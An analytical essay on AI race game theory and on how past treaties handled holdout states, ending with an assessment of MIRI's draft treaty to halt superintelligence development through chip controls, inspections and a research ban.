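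Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking a company's internal models. A company that opts out of a safety regime will probably not let them in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such a company may also become more secretive as the race intensifies. The other developers would then know less about the rival that worries them most than about one another.

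Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, disaster is least likely when nobody knows how capable any team is. With two teams and the values used earlier, the risk is 50 per cent if neither team's capability is known and 67 per cent if both are. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching and responding to each other. A team in Armstrong's model that learns its rival is close behind cuts its precautions, and it has no later chance to reward or punish what the rival does.

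Both results could hold for AI companies, because learning how close a rival is can intensify a race, while learning whether the rival is keeping to a limit can help restrain one. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company's models are below an agreed limit without revealing how far below.

### Three developers instead of two

With only two labs, either both hold back or there is no coalition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs. Each decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

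Gan follows the three labs as they progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The numbers come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are illustrative. If the labs race, they make this transition in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule designed to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent.

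In this model, the total hazard is the average of the hazards the three labs create. By a rough calculation, if one lab adopted the slower pace and the other two raced on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 per cent. If two labs slowed down, it would fall to about 40 per cent, a drop roughly half as large as a common rule would bring.

A lab that slows down alone greatly reduces its chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If one of three labs arrives a year after the other two, its chance falls from 33 per cent to 17 per cent. If it arrives 51 months after them, its chance falls to about 1 per cent.

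The other labs will also react, either by slowing down or by speeding up. Gan finds that a little restraint by one lab makes its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each of the *N* labs would be worth without it, and speed up if the prize is worth less. That threshold is 3 times for three labs but 80 times for ten, so restraint by one of ten labs is much more likely to make the others speed up. When one of the three labs in Gan's example restrains itself heavily, the others slow down, but only part of the way. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab.

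Gan's model supports the same-rules view more than Fudenberg and Koh's results do, largely because it assumes that every lab adds to the danger, not only the leader.

Gan also finds that if all labs published their capability research immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without an agreement. One outsider could undo this too, because reading the others' findings while keeping its own private would give it a head start and a reason to race.

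### Does slowing down help the less careful?

Many people who otherwise favour caution worry that if a careful developer slows down, a careless one will take the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects, in 37 countries, aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as people across all cognitive tasks). Several of those running the projects dismissed safety concerns.

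Roussel and colleagues don't address this directly, because in their model every state that races is equally dangerous. To relax that assumption, suppose a racing leader still has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, but the rival's chance can be higher. Pausing then removes the leader's own risk but makes the rival more likely to win. The table shows how dangerous the rival has to be before the pause does more harm than good, with *σ* at 0.1 and the advantage from racing unchanged.

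| Capability gap | Rival's chance of winning if the leader races | Rival's chance if the leader pauses | Pausing raises the total risk if the rival's own risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 82% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 62% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 38% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 18% | No level |

The argument against pausing is therefore strong when the two are level, since the pause becomes counterproductive once the rival is about 1.6 times as dangerous as the leader. With a gap of 0.2, the rival has to be more than three times as dangerous. With a gap of 0.3, the pause reduces the total risk even if a victory for the rival would mean certain catastrophe. These thresholds would be lower if a pausing leader still carried some risk. The table covers only catastrophes, and many advocates of racing are at least as worried about being dominated by a hostile state.

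The threat of a shared disaster can restrain everyone, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the hazard is high, but this depends on whether holding back makes the disaster less likely. It doesn't in a model by Tan, which Kapelko (2026) describes in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. Suppose that building AGI costs a company 1, the market is worth 3, and the first company gets 80 per cent of it. There is an 80 per cent chance that the system is safe, and if it isn't, both companies lose 10. The first company then expects to lose 1.08 (0.8 × 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −1.08), while the second expects to lose 1.52 (0.2 × 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.52).

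Both companies would be better off if nobody built the system. But each would rather be first than second, and the expected loss of 2 from a disaster doesn't affect that choice because it is the same either way. Tan calls the range of market values in which companies race at a loss the "Suicide Region". A developer is in this position if it believes a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, but not if it believes its own restraint will delay the system or make it safer.

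In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe advocates of racing as believing that AGI could give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every other country. Advocates may add that safety research needs access to the most capable models, so slowing down would delay that research too. On this view, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

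Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of these numbers. They reduce the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because racing increases several risks, including loss of control, misuse and nuclear war, and leaves less time for safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next. They reduce the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage its data centres. With these changes, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

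But if its rival races, a developer still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised numbers therefore describe an assurance problem and don't show that a developer should slow down when a rival is certain to race. They take no position on what to do in that case. They consider it unrealistic because one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race, and neither government investment nor the behaviour of leading labs suggested in 2025 that a race to AGI was already under way.

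Some holdouts can probably be persuaded in this way. A company that races because it fears being overtaken may slow down when its rivals do, but one that doubts the danger may welcome the chance to get ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff when both race might fall below 0, and holding back would be the better choice even against a rival determined to race. That would follow only if holding back made extinction less likely, and in Tan's model it does not.

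### Developers that disagree about the danger

Most of these models assume that the players agree about the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader may still pause when they disagree. If the gap between them is 0.2, and the leader rates the harm from a catastrophe at 5 while the laggard rates it at 1, the leader pauses and the laggard races, just as they did when both rated it at 2. If the two are level, a developer has to rate the harm at 8.9 or more before it will pause beside a rival that is sure to race.

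Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the cost as higher. They point to open letters by researchers, polls in which most Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since November 2023, beginning with Britain's. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but an American poll is weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes, and founding an institute requires a government to give up much less than pausing would.

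People may also race when it is not in their interest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. A company with a large enough lead to tolerate a fast-moving outsider might still panic. In the experiment, the risk fell only on the player who took it, so a careless opponent could beat a careful player but not otherwise harm them. AI developers would have more reason for alarm if a rival's carelessness could cause a disaster that harmed them too.

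Evolutionary models don't require players to calculate at all. They assume that profitable strategies spread as companies copy successful competitors. In *To regulate or not* (2019), players in an AI race either follow safety procedures, which are slow and costly, or ignore them. As in the experiment, only the player who ignores them bears the risk. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a careful player and a careless one split the market each round in proportion to their speed, but the careful player gets the whole market if others discover what the careless one is doing.

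Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1, and a careless company is 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. Two careful companies get 1 each. If a careless company competes with a careful one and is never discovered, the careless company gets 2.4 and the careful one gets 0.6. If it is discovered half the time and loses its whole share when that happens, the careless company gets 1.2 on average and the careful one gets 1.8. The careful company then does better than it would against another careful one, but the careless company still gets slightly more than it would by being careful. Carelessness stops being more profitable only when the chance of discovery rises above 58 per cent. These figures leave out the prize for finishing the race first, which would make carelessness more attractive.

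A company can more easily keep a voluntary safety commitment while a rival refuses to make one if customers or regulators can find out what the rival is doing and will punish it. Kapelko points out that many proposed remedies for AI races rely on a regulator with the power to enforce them, and that no such authority exists above states.

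## How have treaties dealt with states that stayed outside?

The lack of any authority above states shapes the law of treaties. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state without its consent. Under Article 35, a state outside the treaty takes on a duty only by expressly accepting it in writing. The legal commentary *Article 34* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, but adds that it is not absolute.

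A treaty's rule can bind even states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law, which happens when enough states follow it and come to regard it as a legal duty. This usually takes years, and a state that objects throughout can generally stay exempt, so custom is of little use against a determined holdout. States that have signed a treaty but not yet ratified it also must not defeat its purpose, unless they have made clear that they won't join.

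A state may also want to join a treaty but opt out of one of its rules, which lawyers call making a reservation. The Vienna Convention generally allows reservations that the treaty doesn't forbid and that are compatible with its purpose. But every party has to accept the reservation if only a few states negotiated the treaty and each agreed to it only because all of it would apply to everyone. This exception comes close to the view that the same rules must bind everyone.

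Article 34 limits only what a treaty can require of outsiders. Members can still decide whom to trade with, which ships may enter their ports and how to tax companies on their territory, as long as they respect their other obligations. The treaties that have put the most pressure on outsiders have relied on these decisions.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. To take effect, it needed at least eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. It named no country whose ratification was essential. The protocol came into force on 1 January 1989.

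Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, shows how the restrictions widened. Members had to stop importing the first group of controlled chemicals from these countries in 1990 and stop exporting the chemicals to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of listed products that contained the chemicals. They considered extending the ban to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which included many electronics. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible.

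The trade restrictions depended on a country's conduct as well as its membership. If the members found that an outsider fully complied with the rules and had reported its data, they could trade with it as if it had joined. A member that had not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counted as an outsider for that chemical, so a country couldn't avoid the restrictions by joining the treaty but rejecting its expensive parts.

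The encyclopaedia entry *Montreal Protocol* explains that developing countries had separate duties under Article 5 of the protocol. Those with low consumption per person could delay the original limits by ten years. Industrialised countries had to phase out CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and developing countries by 2010. The delay was not enough to persuade China and India to join, as their consumption was still small but could grow quickly. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

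By September 2009 every state had joined the Montreal Protocol. Members have eliminated about 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. According to the encyclopaedia entry, the ozone layer is projected to return to its 1980 level by 2040 in much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. But full membership did not ensure full compliance. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose unexpectedly after 2012, and scientists traced at least 40 per cent of the rise to eastern China.

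How much the trade restrictions contributed is unclear. Members seldom had to use them, because most outsiders joined. An effective threat would produce that result, but so would generous funding or cheap substitutes. The leading countries also had strong reasons of their own to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the United States, the largest consumer of these chemicals, would gain about $1.4 trillion by cutting them even if no other country did, at a cost of about $21 billion. The United States therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

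### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. Its five recognised nuclear powers are the states that had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members accept international inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Two of the five, France and China, didn't join until 1992.

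India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. After India tested a device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on their sales. From 1992 the group generally refused to supply a country unless it opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection. In 2008 it exempted India from this rule without requiring it to join the treaty or give up its weapons.

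This was a large exemption for a country that had defied the regime for decades, and critics warned that it would undermine the treaty. No member has left because of it. However, China later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which had no such exemption. The exemption may therefore have weakened the limits on trade more than it weakened members' commitment to stay non-nuclear.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons and tested five more times. The treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A country can therefore build nuclear expertise as a member and then leave.

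In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 per cent of them American or Russian (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Its figures for the four countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) come to about 490, or 4 per cent. South Africa dismantled its six weapons before joining the treaty in 1991.

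The outsiders' nuclear weapons did not lead many other states to build their own, though Pakistan did so largely in response to India's. The treaty may not fully explain this restraint, since Germany and Japan, for example, also had American protection, which gave them less reason to build weapons.

In 2026 the most serious threat to leave the NPT came from Iran. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the treaty's review conference in May ended without agreement, as it had in 2015 and 2022, this time because of a deadlock over Iran. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports that the lawmakers complained of "structural discrimination" and of inspections that had exposed Iran's facilities without protecting them from attack. A senior lawmaker said on 23 November that parliament could pass a withdrawal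 law quickly, but only after Iran's leadership had decided to leave, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО*. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT* notes that leaving would not in itself mean that Iran would build a weapon, though it would remove a legal duty not to. The lawmakers' complaints suggest that a regime can lose members if they see inspection as a burden with no benefit.

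### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Its drafters wanted every country that might be able to build a bomb to join. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the treaty takes effect only 180 days after 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. Any one of the 44 can therefore keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

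Thirty years later, the test ban treaty is still not in force. It had 179 parties by the end of August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires were missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia had ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023.

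Russia cited America's failure to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty when it withdrew its own ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The US Senate had rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia was also at war in Ukraine and had other reasons to show hostility to the West. The treaty's supporters have had little besides appeals to use against the holdouts. For example, a statement on the website of Japan's Foreign Ministry urges the nine holdouts to ratify without further delay.

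Yet nuclear testing has become rare. The Korea Times counts more than 2,000 tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, a fall from roughly 40 a year to about one every three years. North Korea carried out six of the later tests, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), and India and Pakistan carried out the rest. None of the three ever signed the treaty, and no other state is known to have tested since it opened for signature. This doesn't prove that signing restrained the others, because a government that wants to test has good reason not to sign.

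Part of the decline in testing came before the treaty. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026), and the United States held its last in 1992. Both had enough data from earlier tests to maintain their weapons without further testing. The treaty did produce a worldwide monitoring network, which is already operating. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told AP that it can detect even a relatively small nuclear weapons explosion anywhere. However, inspections at suspected test sites cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

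The major powers now seem to face something like an assurance problem. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume nuclear testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which they deny. A Russian deputy foreign minister said Russia would resume only if the United States did first. Comănescu reports that in November 2026 another Russian official called on the nuclear powers to keep their voluntary moratoria, but admitted that it was "too optimistic" to rule out new tests. The moratoria are fragile enough that a single American or Russian test could end them.

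The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it. If it had required any 35 of them, it could enter into force today. Inspectors could then visit suspected sites in member countries, but not in the United States, Russia or China, so a lower threshold might have achieved less than it seems.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 that the country should not join an agreement that bound only industrialised countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

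To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36 per cent, stayed out. The other industrialised countries had produced 64 per cent, but Russia accounted for 17 per cent and the rest for only 47 per cent, so the American opt-out gave Russia a veto. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

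The Kyoto Protocol had no trade penalty for countries that stayed outside, and its penalties for members were also weak. A member that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. Canada was heading for a large shortfall and withdrew before the penalty could apply.

The countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets met them, some by buying credits from abroad. Their combined emissions fell mainly because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed during the 1990s. World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly because of growth in countries without targets. Both Kyoto and the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries lighter duties, but Montreal's delays had end dates, and its members paid for the transition.

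### Rules that follow ships and companies

Some rules reach outsiders because they apply to ships or companies instead of governments. The main treaty on pollution from ships, MARPOL, took effect in 1983, after 15 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage had joined. Members must also apply its rules to ships from non-member countries in their ports, so that those ships are not treated more favourably. This doesn't conflict with Article 34 because the non-member government has no new duty. Its shipowners have to meet the standard only if they want to use a member's port.

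An owner who registers a ship in a country outside MARPOL gains little unless the ship avoids members' ports. European and Canadian authorities coordinate their inspections, carrying out roughly 17,000 a year and detaining the ship in about 4 per cent of cases. MARPOL's members now account for about 99 per cent of world tonnage.

Port inspections work best for things an inspector can see in port. In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), Ronald Mitchell found that tanker owners often ignored limits on oil discharges at sea, but nearly always installed the equipment the treaty required. Missing equipment is much easier to prove than an illegal discharge far from land.

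The global minimum tax applies a similar idea to large multinational companies. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, while the agreed minimum is 15 per cent. Leaving aside some deductions, it owes another €10 million. The country where it earned the profit has the first claim to that money. If that country doesn't collect it, the parent company's home country can. If neither does, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country can refuse to take part, but it then gives up revenue without saving the company anything.

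The United States never adopted these rules, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied them to American companies. In June the G7 group of large economies agreed to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped the plan. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the official reason for the exemption was that US law already taxed domestic and foreign profits robustly. The accounting firm EY (2026) reports that, for financial years from January 2026, the parent company's home country and third countries can no longer charge American companies top-up taxes, but the companies still have to pay them in the countries where they earn their profits.

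If the low-tax country in the example charges its own top-up tax, an American company still pays the €10 million. If it doesn't, no other country can use the international rules to collect the money. The company then faces only American minimum taxes, which let it average its foreign profits across countries. Low-tax countries may therefore have a new reason not to charge American companies the full minimum.

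The exemption is open in principle to other countries with suitable tax laws, much like the Montreal Protocol's exception for outsiders that comply. But 147 countries and territories accepted the package, and only the United States qualified as of 5 January 2026, according to the accounting network RSM. American tax law may have been good enough to justify part of the exemption. The threat of American retaliation probably mattered too, and a small country could not have made a comparable threat.

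### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus turned the trade penalty into a general model in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can impose through a tax or a permit system. They also charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He preferred this to a charge on the carbon emitted in making each product, because a uniform tariff is simpler and covers much more trade.

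Suppose, using invented numbers, that adopting the club's carbon price would leave a country $5 billion a year worse off, after counting its own benefit from the emissions it cuts. The country sells $200 billion of goods a year to club members. A 3 per cent tariff would cost it up to $6 billion if its exporters bore the whole cost, so it would do better to join. If the club doubled its carbon price, and the cost of joining rose with the square of the price, joining would cost $20 billion, and the tariff would have to exceed 10 per cent to make joining worthwhile. A penalty that works for a modest target may therefore fail for an ambitious one.

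Nordhaus simulated 15 regions with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions did very little to reduce emissions. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to create a large, stable club. At $100, some regions still stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff.

In the model, a small tariff often benefits the countries that impose it, because it lowers the price they pay foreign sellers. Members therefore often have a self-interested reason to carry out the threat, unlike the developers in the earlier example, who lost sales by penalising outsiders. The simulations assume that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus argued that countries would have to change international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. The American response to the minimum tax shows how important the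 assumption of no retaliation is.

### What separates the cases

The cases differ most clearly in whether members could deny outsiders something those outsiders wanted, and in whether outsiders' conduct could undo the members' work.

| Regime | What outsiders lost by staying out | How outsiders could undo the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol** | Trade in the chemicals, and money to replace them | By expanding their own use | Every state joined |
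| **NPT** | Some nuclear trade | By leading their rivals to arm | Nine nuclear powers, four of them outside |
| **Test ban** | Very little | By testing, if others followed | Not in force, but tests are rare |
| **Kyoto Protocol** | Very little | By increasing their emissions | Members met their targets, but world emissions rose |
| **Port inspections** | Use of members' ports | By trading only among themselves | Nearly all tonnage is under the treaty |
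| **Minimum tax** | The advantage of a low tax rate | By retaliating, if large enough | American companies have a partial exemption |

Important outsiders stayed out when they had little to lose, as with Kyoto. Most joined or followed the rules anyway if they stood to lose trade or access to ports. Exclusion has worked less well when the outsider valued something more than what the members could withhold. North Korea accepted severe sanctions to keep its weapons, and India waited more than 30 years for nuclear trade. A very large economy can also threaten the members in return, as the United States did over the global minimum tax.

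Opt-outs do not always defeat a treaty's purpose. The few hundred warheads outside the NPT are dangerous, but other countries still have reason to remain without nuclear weapons. Under Kyoto, growth in emissions outside the targets outweighed the cuts within them. The test ban is harder to classify. North Korea's six tests did not end the major powers' moratoria, but one American test might, so which states stay outside can matter more than how many do.

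Six treaties and tax agreements are too few to prove any of this. Montreal and Kyoto differed in cost as well as in trade penalties. Replacing a few families of chemicals was far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, which may explain both why governments accepted strict penalties in the Montreal treaty and why it succeeded. If governments agree to punish outsiders mainly when the problem is easy to solve, penalties will look more effective than they are.

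No one can observe what would have happened without each treaty, either. The United States might have stopped testing anyway, and Japan might have remained without nuclear weapons. The list also leaves out agreements that failed before governments signed anything, including any that failed because their supporters insisted that every state join.

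## How could an AI agreement work without every country?

Treaties have usually drawn in reluctant states when the members controlled something those states wanted, such as trade or port access. In AI, the nearest equivalent is the supply of specialised chips, which developers need in large numbers to train frontier models. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a draft treaty that relies heavily on controlling these chips.

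MIRI's draft treaty is a hard test for the coalition view, because MIRI expects a superintelligence built anywhere with present methods to kill everyone. MIRI still argues that the treaty could work with only some countries in it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains the full draft agreement, that a halt must extend to all countries, but their plan doesn't require every country to agree to it. Members would stop their own development, then keep everyone else from building superintelligence by withholding chips and, if that failed, by force.

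### A halt led by two countries

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates inspections. Other countries could join the agreement without getting a seat on the Council.

Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps developers count to measure computation. That is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. People could keep using existing models.

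Within 120 days, members would place every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for banned training and track new chips from the factory onwards.

Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They could not fund, host, teach or otherwise assist such research anywhere, so an American company could not escape the ban by paying a laboratory in a non-member country to do the work.

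Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members could buy chips, use the coalition's computing power for approved purposes and, if they were poor, get technical help. If any country started a dangerous project, members would first try measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. These "protective actions" could target both members and outsiders.

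A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment.

### Who has the chips?

A few companies dominate the supply of advanced AI chips. In 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designed the vast majority of them, and TSMC in Taiwan made around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three plants could run the process used to make most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML made the lithography machines those plants needed. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominated the market for high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips also need.

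China is trying to reproduce each of these steps and already makes some notable AI chips. Its membership would therefore both stop America's closest rival and close off the most likely alternative source of chips. If China stayed out, it could supply other outsiders as well as itself.

The plan also needs the countries that control the other steps, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. China disputes Taiwan's statehood, which makes it hard for Taiwan to sign a treaty. But Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. MIRI adds that any country with a very large stock of advanced chips has to join. Participation matters much less for countries that have few chips and don't help make them.

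The countries likely to stay out are also behind in AI development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. In 2026, Amodei estimated that the American lead was six to twelve months at most, which suggests that the gap between the United States and China is still small. The estimate for other countries is rougher, and it depends on their being able to get chips.

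Published models may help outsiders catch up sooner. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can keep using the ones with public weights. The draft agreement limits further training of such models to 10²³ operations, but an outsider with 16 H100s could reach that limit in about 73 days.

How well chip controls work depends on the size of the project. The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates with a calculation for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report to the government.

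| Number of H100s | Could other countries find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | Perhaps only with difficulty | 117 days | 32 years |
| **1,000** | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| **10,000** | Probably | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| **100,000** | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

An outsider with a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the treaty's limit in less than two weeks, but would need more than three years for the larger run. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, so exceeding it would not necessarily cause a disaster. The controls are much better at preventing very large training runs than every banned one.

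Smuggling is a serious weakness. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. One per cent of the lower figure would be enough for the cluster of 1,000. Under the treaty, China would be helping to stop smuggling and inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory, so the losses should be smaller, but they would have to stay small for a long time.

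### Better algorithms need fewer chips

MIRI concedes that outsiders could keep improving their algorithms and so need fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would soon be much more useful.

| Years of further progress | Time 16 H100s would need to match a run of 10²⁴ operations today |
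|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months |
| 2 | 81 days |
| 3 | 27 days |
| 4 | 9 days |

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an outsider with 1 per cent of the leading developer's computing power could match the leader's position at the start of the halt after about 4.2 years, since 3 to the power of 4.2 is roughly 100. MIRI points out that the outsider's chips would also break down and become obsolete. But even if it lost a third of its chips each year, its effective computing power would still double annually.

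MIRI's main answer is the ban on research. Much past progress came from companies in countries that would be members, so outsiders working alone would probably progress more slowly. At a third of the old rate, the outsider with 1 per cent would need about 13 years. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and progress can come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equivalent to around two years of progress at once. Withholding chips could delay outsiders for a long time, but probably not for as long as the members want.

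In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption may already be out of date. A year later, Amodei said progress was accelerating partly because developers were using AI to build the next generation of models. If models can do useful AI research, members of an agreement have to worry about how outsiders use existing models as well as which new ones they train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors would find this use much harder to check than training.

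### Researchers, secret projects and costs

Researchers could move to countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Members could interview them, track where they work and pay them to do safer research. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Researchers who went abroad to do banned work would risk arrest.

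These measures would probably deter many people with families and careers in member countries, but they would do little about researchers who already live in outside countries and don't want to leave. A frontier project also doesn't need thousands of people. The paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors, and the one on Kimi K2, another Chinese model, lists 168. A country could assemble a team of that size more easily than it could build a chip industry, so the ban on assistance works best alongside the chip controls.

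A member could also cheat by moving secret work to a country outside the agreement. The ban on assistance makes this illegal, and members would offer asylum to people who exposed it. But outsiders don't have to admit inspectors, while members must do so within 24 hours if the Executive Council orders a surprise inspection. The United States or China could also block an inspection of its own territory, because the Council acts only by consensus. The two would therefore have to rely on satellites, spies and informants to watch each other and the outsiders.

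Watching outsiders costs money even if they are harmless. Suppose there are 20 countries, and the members split equally a cost of 1 for each outsider they monitor. Each member pays 9 if there are two members, 1 if there are ten, and about 0.11 if there are 18. Small countries therefore have good reason to wait until others have joined. The draft deals with this fairly well by having Executive Council members pay the regular budget, although they might resent the expense if few others joined.

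Companies in member countries may object to competition from companies outside the agreement. Those companies could sell more capable AI and keep the profits, but no court could make them pay for a disaster that killed everyone. MIRI expects companies in member countries to lobby against joining for this reason. It proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-members, which would protect their companies at home but not in other markets. Members would also give up more under the ban as non-members' products improved.

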